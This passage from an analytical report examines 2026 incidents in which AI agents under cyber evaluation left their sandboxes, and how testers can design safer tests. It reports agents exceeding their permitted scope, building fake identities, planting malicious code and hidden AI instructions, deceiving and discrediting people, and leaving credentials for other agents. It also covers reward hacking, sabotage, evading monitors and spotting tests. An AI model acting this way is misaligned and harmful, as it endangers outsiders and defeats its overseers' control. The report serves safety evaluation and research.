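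The registration record had no effect, as Anthropic expected, because Opus 4.7 already knew that the business was real. It was mistaken about what it had permission to do, because it assumed that a system with the right name that it could reach from the exercise network must be part of the exercise. Anthropic's false statement probably made this assumption more natural, because if the network had no internet access, the organisers must have put every reachable system there.

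Mythos 5 behaved differently. Just before it committed to the malicious package, the researchers added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, about as often as before. It stopped only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. After that, no replay led to an upload by the original route, though in 22% the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

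The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next turn, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays, compared with none when there was no reminder. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and to 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal-model transcripts.

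Replays cast doubt on the most hopeful part of the July account, in which the internal model recognised a real company and stopped. When replayed from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is true. When the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, the model never backed off.

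Anthropic also replayed the transcripts with other models. From the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, and the newer Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. Both models were given the same false statement about the internet, so that statement alone cannot explain what Mythos 5 did. But the comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because Anthropic selected these transcripts for the harm a particular model had done in them, and that model could be expected to do badly when it replayed the same moment. On the internal model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back.

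### Limits on permission and signs of realism

In these replays, a clear limit on what the model was allowed to do changed its behaviour more than realistic detail did. AISI found something similar when it studied its own incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work from which the model continued its task. When they added as many as 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

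The distinction between permission and realism is not sharp, though. The line that stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays was a plain statement about realism, while some of AISI's 16 facts came close to saying that the maintainer was out of scope, and they failed. Position may explain part of this, because Anthropic's line was in the latest output and AISI's facts were in a summary of past work. The experiment with reminders suggests that recent text has more influence. Vagueness probably matters too, since a model inclined to continue can explain away a certificate more easily than a direct order.

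In July, Anthropic thought its models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained what was in scope. Other research only partly supports this. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), coding agents proposed no out-of-scope commands once the researchers had added statements of scope, but the requests were harmless and the statements were complete by design. *ScopeBench* (2026) is a harder test, with 30 security tasks in which the flag always lies outside the stated scope, so an agent that respects the limit cannot succeed. Agents often ignored the limit, and a second check also found 331 violations in runs where they submitted no flag. A written limit therefore seems to work best when the agent can finish its job within it, but three of the four models in Anthropic's incidents had either lost their target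 or failed against it for a very long time.

These findings rest on few transcripts. There were seven runs, four of them of the same task, and Anthropic examined only three of the four incidents in depth. Replaying one moment 48 times gives a fairly precise rate for that moment, but it adds no new situations. The replays also start after the model has already taken many questionable steps, and the researchers added their limits only at that point. Anthropic has not reported the most direct experiment, which would be to run the tasks from the beginning with a truthful prompt, with and without a statement of scope. Its simulated replications do start from the beginning, but they were not designed to isolate the effect of that statement.

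The incidents don't give a usable base rate either. Six of the seven runs came from a set of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, but that set includes every run in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible. We can fairly conclude that explicit limits strongly affected what Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 did at the moments studied. Such limits may plausibly matter more than realism for AI agents in general, but AISI's result supports that hypothesis for only one of these models.

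### Truthful prompts and a way to stop

The effect of false statements on a model is easier to establish. In one set of replays, Anthropic wrote the first sentence of the internal model's reasoning, describing its surroundings. The model backed off every time the sentence described the situation as real, and never when it described the internet as simulated. Putting a sentence in the model's own reasoning is a stronger intervention than putting it in a prompt, but the result shows how much a model's behavior can depend on what it believes about its surroundings.

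A false prompt therefore makes the test less reliable as well as harming people outside it. If a tester tells an agent that everything is simulated and the agent then attacks a stranger, the tester cannot easily tell how much of the attack came from willingness to do harm and how much from trust in what the agent was told. Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its answer to this question, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The capability score is also less reliable, because an agent that spends hours on a real company's website is not working on the task.

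Testers sometimes have good reasons to mislead a model, particularly to limit evaluation awareness in propensity evaluations. If they present a simulation as real, nobody gets hurt when the model behaves badly. But presenting the real world as a simulation gives the model a reason to be careless where it needs to be careful. The open connection also fails the first condition for a proportionate test, since it could not help answer any question the testers had chosen to ask.

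A better prompt would describe the network based on the harness's check at the start of the run, list the systems in scope, and rule out all others, even those the agent can reach. Because instructions lose their effect over time, the harness could repeat the limit whenever the agent contacts a new system. These measures would not replace a closed network, but they would make the agent less likely to test the boundary and make its behaviour easier to interpret.

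The agent also needs a way to stop. Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. When replayed from the later point where it had been debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time, so the option works best early. The option might also lead a model to abandon a hard but solvable task, which would lower its capability score. The harness could limit this by checking whether the target still responds before it accepts the model's reason for stopping.

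## The UK AI Security Institute: internet access granted on purpose

In July 2026, AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, some of them used it against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of an unrelated open-source project to accept malicious code.

### The test and the case for open access

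AISI was comparing a new cyber range with one it already had. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs, and put the agents in virtual machines that separated them from the rest of its systems. According to the account OpenAI (2026) published on 4 August, each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. AISI switched off the developers' misuse filters. Of the three axes of isolation, AISI protected the host well and left the network open.

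AISI said it allowed the open connection so that agents could download the tools they needed and so that the conditions would "reflect what a capable human attacker could do". It added that such configurations had been common practice in frontier testing, and that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations of models.

These reasons carry some weight, since a test without an attacker's usual tools can underestimate a model's abilities, and AISI tests some models before the public can use them. But the exercise also had the narrower purpose of comparing two ranges, and for that, having the same conditions on both matters more than realism. A restricted network would distort the comparison only if one range depended much more on downloaded tools than the other, so that agents were slowed down more on that range.

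### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI later catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes at length, gives the same totals for runs and actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
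| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The other five models never misbehaved in their 44 runs, which is weak evidence that they are safe. If AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine, and a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs would still have about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of completing nine without misbehaving.

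In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for words related to the exercise and found a project that it took to be part of it. It submitted an apparent bug fix containing malicious code to the project. Over about a day and a half, it also emailed the maintainers under invented names, planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages, and used a second account to vouch for the first. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent denied the charge and tried to make its earlier activity look harmless.

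People outside the test stopped it. According to SC Media, a 24-year-old named Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer that the submission contained malware, and the agent tried to discredit him in response. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment made for that purpose, and the agent briefly had access to that environment.

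AISI found no real-world harm, but it is less clear how close the attack came to causing some. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports AISI's view that earlier versions of the code could have compromised developers or users if the maintainer had accepted them and somebody had run them. The final version relied on an address inside the cyber range, so it would not have worked anywhere else. That was lucky, since nobody at AISI had designed it as a safeguard. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

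### Traces that later runs found

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* adds that the messages included login details, and that one agent wrote rules asking the others to use a shared request limit carefully and pass on any solution.

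GPT-5.6 Sol's run was connected to the others in the same way. The model found a GitHub login that another developer's agent (presumably Mythos 5) had left in public, and used it while looking for a way into the range. It also registered accounts with outside companies. In its second unsanctioned action, Sol tried to make a server inside its sandbox reachable from the public internet. The server held attack code for software used in the range. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence that anyone had connected to the server. If it had worked, outsiders could have reached into the test through a connection that AISI had granted for downloading tools.

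At OpenAI, the agents had communicated through a package server that the company owned and could wipe. AISI's virtual machines had no shared server of that kind, and the agents used a public website instead. Restoring a virtual machine to its original state between runs does not undo changes that agents have made on the internet, so AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left behind.

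Because the runs were not independent, the 21% in the table is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions from a clean start, though it fairly describes what happened that week. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, and some of the other eight runs might have gone differently if that agent had left nothing behind. Sol might have had one action instead of two if AISI had tested it alone. With independent runs, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but that figure cannot be relied on here.

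The capability scores have the same weakness, because an agent that starts with another agent's notes and accounts is taking an easier test than the first agent did.

### How a routine test went wrong

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards. AISI's shorter public account focuses mainly on the task's difficulty, the prompt, the monitoring and an outdated judgement of risk.

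The task was hard, and in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going out of scope. These runs resemble the impossible tasks at OpenAI and Anthropic, except that here a solution existed, though the agent had reason to think otherwise. The misconfigured prompt cannot fully explain the agent's behaviour, because in some runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and behaved the same way.

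The prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. It did not specify how they could use the internet connection, and it did not prohibit deceiving people. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

A list of forbidden systems will always have gaps, because nobody can list every stranger on the internet. Mythos 5 reasoned badly about whether one such stranger, the maintainer, was real. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident for AISI and asked models that question, they catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all in favour of the maintainer being simulated. Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project as evidence, although many human developers keep one. Other arguments were circular. In one, the model reasoned that the exercise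 must have a solution and that every other route looked blocked, so the maintainer must be the intended route. In another, it recognised that attacking an outsider would be wrong, but took this as evidence that the maintainer was not an outsider, since a real exercise would never authorise such an attack.

A prompt that forbids everything it does not list would make this less likely, because the agent would not have to decide whether somebody is real. The network would still have to enforce the limit, since Mythos 5 tends to gradually exceed written limits over a long run.

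AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and if the agent had not used Tor, that activity might well have continued until the runs ended. NSFOCUS puts the full record at over 212,000 messages, or around 1,700 per run. That is too many for a person to read live, but an automated monitor could have read them and passed the worst to a person.

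The fourth cause is probably the most important, because it explains why AISI left the other three in place. AISI had decided that open access was an acceptable risk, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had plenty of evidence of the improvement. Its website's publications list shows that in May it found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster. On 21 July, it announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

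AISI's test started four days later, which gave a government body little time to change course, and looking up a flag is much less serious than deceiving a stranger. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity, but Willison, reading the same report, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given an open network and disabled filters. One way to avoid the problem is to approve internet access for a particular model on a particular test, so that a stronger model needs new approval.

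### Which observations needed a live connection

The internet access AISI granted meets the first condition for a proportionate test, because tools from the internet can help an agent show its full ability. It meets the second condition only if AISI could not have learned the same thing more safely, which depends on what AISI wanted to observe.

| What a tester might want to observe | What the tester needs |
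|---|---|
| Whether an agent can break into the simulated networks with an attacker's usual tools | The tools, installed beforehand, and no internet |
| Whether it can find and choose its own tools | A private archive of software and documentation, or downloads from a short list of sites |
| Whether it goes out of scope when it gets stuck | Imitation websites and invented people |
| Whether its deception would work on a person | Volunteers who have agreed to take part, on a private project |
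| How a real website's defences respond to it | The website's consent, and accounts set aside for the test |

AISI's stated reasons concern the first two rows, and neither requires letting an agent open accounts, send email or post on a public site. AISI also could not have learned much from the 19 actions about the models' ability to solve the range. OpenAI notes that Sol's actions were unnecessary for the task. The project that Mythos 5 attacked had no connection with the range, so a successful attack would have created victims without yielding a flag.

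Reading and writing often happen on the same site. Many security tools are on GitHub, for example, so a tester who lets the agent download them may also let it submit code to other people's projects. A list of permitted sites is too coarse to prevent this. The tester would need a filter that allows downloads but blocks logins and uploads, or a copy of the tools in an archive with no outside connection. The archive is safer, because the filter still lets the agent send requests to real servers.

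A human attacker can search the whole internet for an obscure tool that an archive may not contain. The tester could measure how much this affects scores by running a small number of attempts on the live internet, with a person approving each contact with a new system, and comparing the scores with those from the archive. If the scores are close, the archive is good enough; otherwise, the tester has learned which tools are missing and can usually add them.

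AISI wrote that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had a milder measure available. It has not described any observation in this test that those controls would have prevented. On the published evidence, the open connection therefore fails the second condition.

### A useful discovery and the people exposed to it

AISI's serious defence is that the test revealed something important. It said this was the first time it had seen unprompted "deception of this severity that was targeted at a real person". Before July, researchers had seen such behaviour mostly in artificial settings, where a sceptic could reply that the model was playing along with an obvious fiction. AISI argues that it exists to find this kind of behaviour before more capable models are in wide use. Its later simulations also started from this incident. Without it, probably nobody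 would have thought to write a scenario in which an agent invents a reviewer to praise its own malware.

The live run was less conclusive than this suggests. Mythos 5 called its targets "personas" and said they belonged to the exercise, and AISI has said it cannot be certain when the model understood that it was acting on the real world. A sceptic can therefore still argue that the model thought it was in an exercise, although the attack would have been just as dangerous to the maintainer either way. AISI has since reproduced the attack in simulations with no internet connection, which suggests that a tester looking for this behaviour could have found it without a real victim.

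AISI was not looking for deception either. The test measured capability, and AISI discovered the deception through an alert about network traffic. A tester has to justify granting access by what it could reasonably expect to learn at the time. Otherwise, any accident would be justified if somebody learned enough from it.

The objection on the other side is that the maintainer, the people who received the emails and the project's users had not consented to take part in a test of an AI model and did not know about it. A university researcher who wanted to send deceptive messages to strangers would normally need an ethics committee's approval first, and would have to explain the deception to them afterwards. AISI notified the GitHub users the agent had dealt with, but it had not planned for the test to involve them.

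The harm to these people appears to have been small, perhaps some hours of work and an unpleasant surprise. The risk beforehand was larger, because malicious code in a public project can reach everyone who installs it, and those users would have depended on a maintainer who did not know that a frontier model with its filters off was working on the problem. They also stood to gain very little from the test beyond what everyone gains from better knowledge of AI models. The convenience of unrestricted downloads seems unlikely to outweigh this, so the third condition probably fails as well.

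AISI, rather than the models' developers, is responsible for that choice because it ran the operation, as Martin argues in *Control ownership perspective*. He also praises AISI for accepting this openly, and the praise seems deserved. AISI published its account a week after the alert, with a technical report that set out its own mistakes, and other testers can learn from it. That openness is a good reason to trust AISI's later work, but it doesn't affect whether the access was justified.

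### The new policy and later findings

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly, requiring staff to justify it each time instead of granting it by default. It would monitor evaluations as they ran. It would also reconsider how it designs tests, including checking that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. AISI began searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour and arranged for METR to review the incident independently.

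On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made the three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. It called this the first phase of the work.

The developers also have some influence over these conditions. AISI receives its models under voluntary agreements, according to Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. A developer can therefore attach terms before it lets a tester switch off the filters. OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August, six days after AISI had contained it. It then said it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how outside testers notify it of incidents.

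The alignment investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues, which AISI published on 23 October, gives a reason not to relax the controls for a model that seems to understand its limits. In replays that added facts about the maintainer, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though about four such facts were enough for it to say, more often than not when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. A tester who asks a model about scope before a run and gets the right answers has therefore learned little about what it will do several hundred actions later.

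Newer models did better in the replays, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. If awareness explains much of the improvement, a newer model might behave well in the replay but badly on a live connection when it believes it is doing ordinary work. AISI (2026) therefore says that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

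The new policy's effect will depend on what AISI accepts as a justification. In July, AISI accepted the argument that real attackers have the internet, which applies to every cyber test. A stricter policy would require staff to name an observation they cannot make with an archive or an imitation website, list the sites and actions needed to make it, and block the rest.

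## Simulated internets: repeating the incidents without real targets

Testers can have another language model write each page of an imitation website when the agent requests it, instead of building the site themselves. The same model can also write emails from the people behind the site. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic used simulations of this kind to find out which of its models would behave the same way again. The simulations put no outsiders at risk, but a capable model can often tell that its surroundings are invented, which makes the results hard to interpret.

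### How a language model stands in for the internet

Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three models. The target is the model under test. The auditor receives a short brief, called a seed instruction, and simulates everything around the target by writing the user's messages and the result of every tool call. The judge scores the finished transcript. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the version it develops with AISI, lists over 170 ready-made seeds.

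Suppose the target writes a command to upload a software package. In an ordinary test, the harness would run the command in a sandbox. In a simulated internet, it instead passes the command to the auditor, which writes the reply a real package site might have sent. Later, the auditor may write that a stranger has installed the package. No computer has run the command, and the package exists only as text in the transcript. The target therefore cannot reach an outside system, provided the auditor answers every tool call and has no live tools of its own.

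The main alternatives are a built network of real machines, such as a cyber range, and recorded data from real use.

| | Simulated environment | Built network | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent deals with | Text that another model writes | Real computers and software | The stored beginning of a real session, which the new model continues |
| Best suited to showing | What an agent is willing to do in a rare or dangerous situation | Whether an attack works | How often common misbehaviour occurs |
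| What could leave the test | Nothing, if every tool is simulated | Whatever the boundary lets through | Private information in the recordings |
| Main weakness | Signs that somebody invented it | Cost, and no real people | It covers only situations that have already come up |

A simulation gives little evidence about a model's skill, because the auditor decides whether an attack succeeds. In one replication, Anthropic made the attacks simple so that the result would depend on the model's willingness to carry them out.

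### Three replications

Anthropic ran its replications on an internal tool related to Petri, with more elaborate features. In the capture-the-flag scenario, the model could solve the task only by going outside the stated scope, onto a realistic simulated internet. In Anthropic's real incidents, by contrast, the prompts had stated no scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted a malicious item such as a doctored package, deceived a person, or broke into a third party's system.

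In the sandbox scenario, the model received ordinary tasks in software engineering, data work and systems administration. It could not complete any of them without probing or crossing a simulated boundary.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag scenario | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
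| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic gives 150 runs for the first scenario. If that means 150 per model, the gap between Mythos 5 and the others is far too large to be chance, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are indistinguishable. The newest models do improve on Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but Opus 4.7, which attacked a real business, had a lower rate than either of them. This column is therefore more evidence of one very bad model than of steady progress. The sandbox column looks more like progress. By Anthropic's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls the model most likely to try.

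The choice of scenario may also exaggerate Mythos 5's lead in the first column, because Anthropic wrote that scenario to reproduce things Mythos 5 had done. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a simulation where models at a fictional AI company were given an experiment to run that they might object to on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did so in 200 runs. But the researchers had refined the scenario partly against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they caution that a low rate for another model may only mean that they had not found a version that would lead it to sabotage the work.

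Anthropic's last scenario was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The model received a task with no honest solution, along with a simulated package service, a message board where earlier agents had left notes, and a simulated Hugging Face. None of the eight models in the table attacked it. This result is reassuring about those models, but it doesn't test the explanation of the original incident, because that incident involved OpenAI's agents.

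### The model trained on exploitable tasks

If no model misbehaves in a scenario, the scenario may be a bad test. Anthropic could rule this out because a ninth model, a variant of Opus 4.8, attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs.

Anthropic had trained this variant to misbehave as part of a study of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn its training reward without doing the task. According to Anthropic, the researchers collected 80 real training environments that were open to this kind of cheating. Either a model had exploited the environment during a training run or a quality review had found it to be exploitable. The researchers trained a model on these environments and then tested it in simulations where another language model wrote every tool result.

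The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to its developer and to outsiders. It also tampered with its own reward, gave bioweapons advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several public models.

This before-and-after comparison is probably the most useful result of the replications. Both versions faced the same flawed simulated world, so its flaws alone cannot explain why they behaved differently. The comparison suggests that learning to cheat on flawed tasks can lead a model to attack other people's systems, which fits OpenAI's finding that its own training had rewarded some attempts to get round obstacles.

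The experiment used a much higher share of flawed environments than normal training does, though. Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their flaws, whereas a review in April flagged just over 10% of its production environments for various problems. Anthropic reinstated those only after fixing them. The experiment shows that this cause can produce the behaviour, but not how much it contributed to what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic says that cheating in training was not the only cause of its incidents.

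The range for the 38% figure, roughly 26% to 52%, corresponds to about 50 runs. If the other models had as many runs, zero attacks would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 6%.

### A model that is right to call the world fake

Anthropic reviewed the harmful capture-the-flag runs and found that in every one, the model had called the environment or the people in it fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it took the infrastructure to be real but decided the people were bots or actors. It never did severe harm after writing that both the infrastructure and the people were real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also acted harmfully only when they said the environment was a simulation.

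It was a simulation, and the people were language models. There are two ways to read this.

On the first reading, the harm is an artefact of the setup. A machine writes the messages from supposed humans, and they sound machine-written. A model that notices this has good reason to think nobody can get hurt, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do to a real company.

Under the second explanation, the model's task is impossible within the rules, and it decides that the world is fake because that gives it a reason to carry on. Such a model would reach the same conclusion on the real internet, so it is right in the simulation only by luck.

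For Mythos 5, the second reading has strong support, because the model made the same claims during its real attack, when they were false. However, Anthropic had told it that there was no internet, which partly explains the mistake. The differences between models are also evidence that the results are not purely an artefact of the simulation. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 and should be at least as good at spotting an imitation, yet it was less likely to conclude that it was in one, and less likely to do severe harm when it did reach that conclusion.

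But biased reasoning does not fully explain the figures either. Anthropic scored its models for biased reasoning in 12 other simulated scenarios, on a scale where 10 is worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.7, though it had done severe harm almost four times as often in the capture-the-flag scenario. Something else, perhaps recklessness, must explain the difference.

Three experiments could help to tell the readings apart.

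- A tester could show each simulated result to a fresh copy of the model, without the task. If the fresh copies also call it fake, the agent was reading the evidence fairly. Anthropic did this with the real Mythos 5 transcript but did not repeat it for the simulated runs.
- A tester could run two versions of the same world that differ only in whether the task has a permitted solution. If the agent calls the world fake much more often when it is stuck, the need for an excuse is affecting its judgement.
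- A tester could make the simulation more realistic. Harm that comes from obvious fakery should become rarer, while harm that comes from biased reasoning should mostly remain.

The answer may matter less for safety than it seems. If a model attacks whenever it thinks it is in a simulation, and is right about this 99 times out of 100, one in 100 of its attacks is still on a real target. Anthropic therefore treats reasoning from "this is simulated" to "harm is acceptable" as a problem in itself. It found reckless or dishonest acts justified this way in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in tasks on imitation websites and applications.

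### Measuring evaluation awareness

The third experiment requires a way to measure realism. Researchers have several, which often give conflicting results. The simplest is to read the agent's reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found such remarks in 26.8% of GPT-5.2's runs on tests for scheming and in 0.018% of its real conversations. This count gives a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, since it can do so without mentioning it.

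Another way to find out whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange served a real need. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real session. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In a 2025 benchmark, models scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

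Li and colleagues also show that such scores are fragile. A set of questions chosen for one model can understate another's ability by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between their best and worst models. The scores also depend on which model took part in the real sessions, because every judge found sessions with Claude models more lifelike. Nobody has tested whether the models answer honestly.

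A third measure is the realism win rate, which *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) applied to Petri. A judge model sees one test transcript and one real one and picks the real one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test by mistake, so 50% would mean that it cannot tell them apart. Comparing pairs helps because models can also mistake real sessions for tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently did with real coding sessions. But the result depends on the judge. Menon, in *Measuring eval awareness*, found that judges favour whichever transcript comes second. With Sonnet 4.5 as judge, win rates also implied 28 to 45 percentage points more realism than the same model's direct ratings. Sonnet 4.5 was the main judge Kissane and colleagues used, so their absolute figures may be too high.

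Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for awareness of being tested that the model never expresses. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internals are open to inspection in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In each, they found a pattern of activity that separated test questions from ordinary chats better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would show it (correlation below 0.19). The pattern may partly reflect the style of benchmark questions. Even so, a model's failure to mention being tested is weak evidence that it is unaware of the test.

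### What awareness does to behaviour

When Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the internal pattern, the models more often talked about being tested. Li and colleagues cite other experiments in which changing similar patterns also changed safety-relevant behaviour. Awareness of being tested can therefore affect what a model does in a test.

It is less clear whether recognising a test makes a model behave better or worse. The usual worry is that the model will behave better. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model so often spoke of being tested. Anthropic's harmful runs suggest that a model can instead behave worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion of a test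 and in 4 of the 8 where it did not, a difference far too small to interpret.

Since awareness can raise or lower the rate measured in simulation, a tester cannot treat that rate as a minimum or a maximum, or correct it by a standard amount.

### Making a simulation harder to spot

Some clues that a scenario is a test come from the task, such as an unusual amount of authority or a convenient chance to misbehave. Others come from the environment, such as tool results that contradict each other. A tester can usually remove clues in the environment, but removing those in the task may remove what the test was meant to measure.

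Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried to make the simulated environment more realistic with a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds by hand. Together, these changes cut Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. Making the user's prompts look human-written seems to achieve much less, judging by the title of *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*.

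Real materials help more. When Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% on coding tasks with an impossible test. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with the same materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. A dramatic enough situation looks like a test even with realistic materials, which is a problem for simulating attacks on third parties.

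*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that uses a copy of the target model to judge realism. The auditor drafts several versions of each message, the copy criticises them, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the one most like real use. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5, so the more capable models could still usually tell the test from real use. In coding scenarios, running the target inside a real product harness also raised the rate for Sonnet 4.6, from 9% to 21%, and combined well with the first method.

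The method also requires a lot of computing power and gives a copy of the tested model some influence over the test. The researchers saw no sign of collusion, but they did not study the possibility in depth.

More realistic tests have had mixed effects on how often models misbehave. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that concerning behaviour rose in three models and fell in GPT-5.5. They also report that a similar tool for testing Google's Gemini agents measured almost no sabotage once the environments were more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave.

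These results don't show which interpretation of Anthropic's runs is right, because making a scenario more realistic also changes it in other ways. The refined audits were longer, subtler and more gradual. GPT-5.5 had mostly misbehaved in crude situations, with documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to contact, and these situations never arose in the realistic versions. Anthropic noticed something similar with Petri 2.0, where some models missed the better-hidden opportunities to misbehave. A fall in harm may therefore mean only that the models no longer encountered or noticed the situations that tempted them. Comparing a solvable task with an impossible one avoids this problem, because the environment around the task stays the same.

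### Starting from real sessions

Tests can avoid most fake content by using recorded data. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replays as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests.

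Agents are harder to replay because their next step usually depends on what a tool returns. OpenAI could not let an unreleased model act on live systems, since the test itself might then cause the harm it was meant to predict. Instead, it used another model to write the tool results and gave that model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a store of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. A judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

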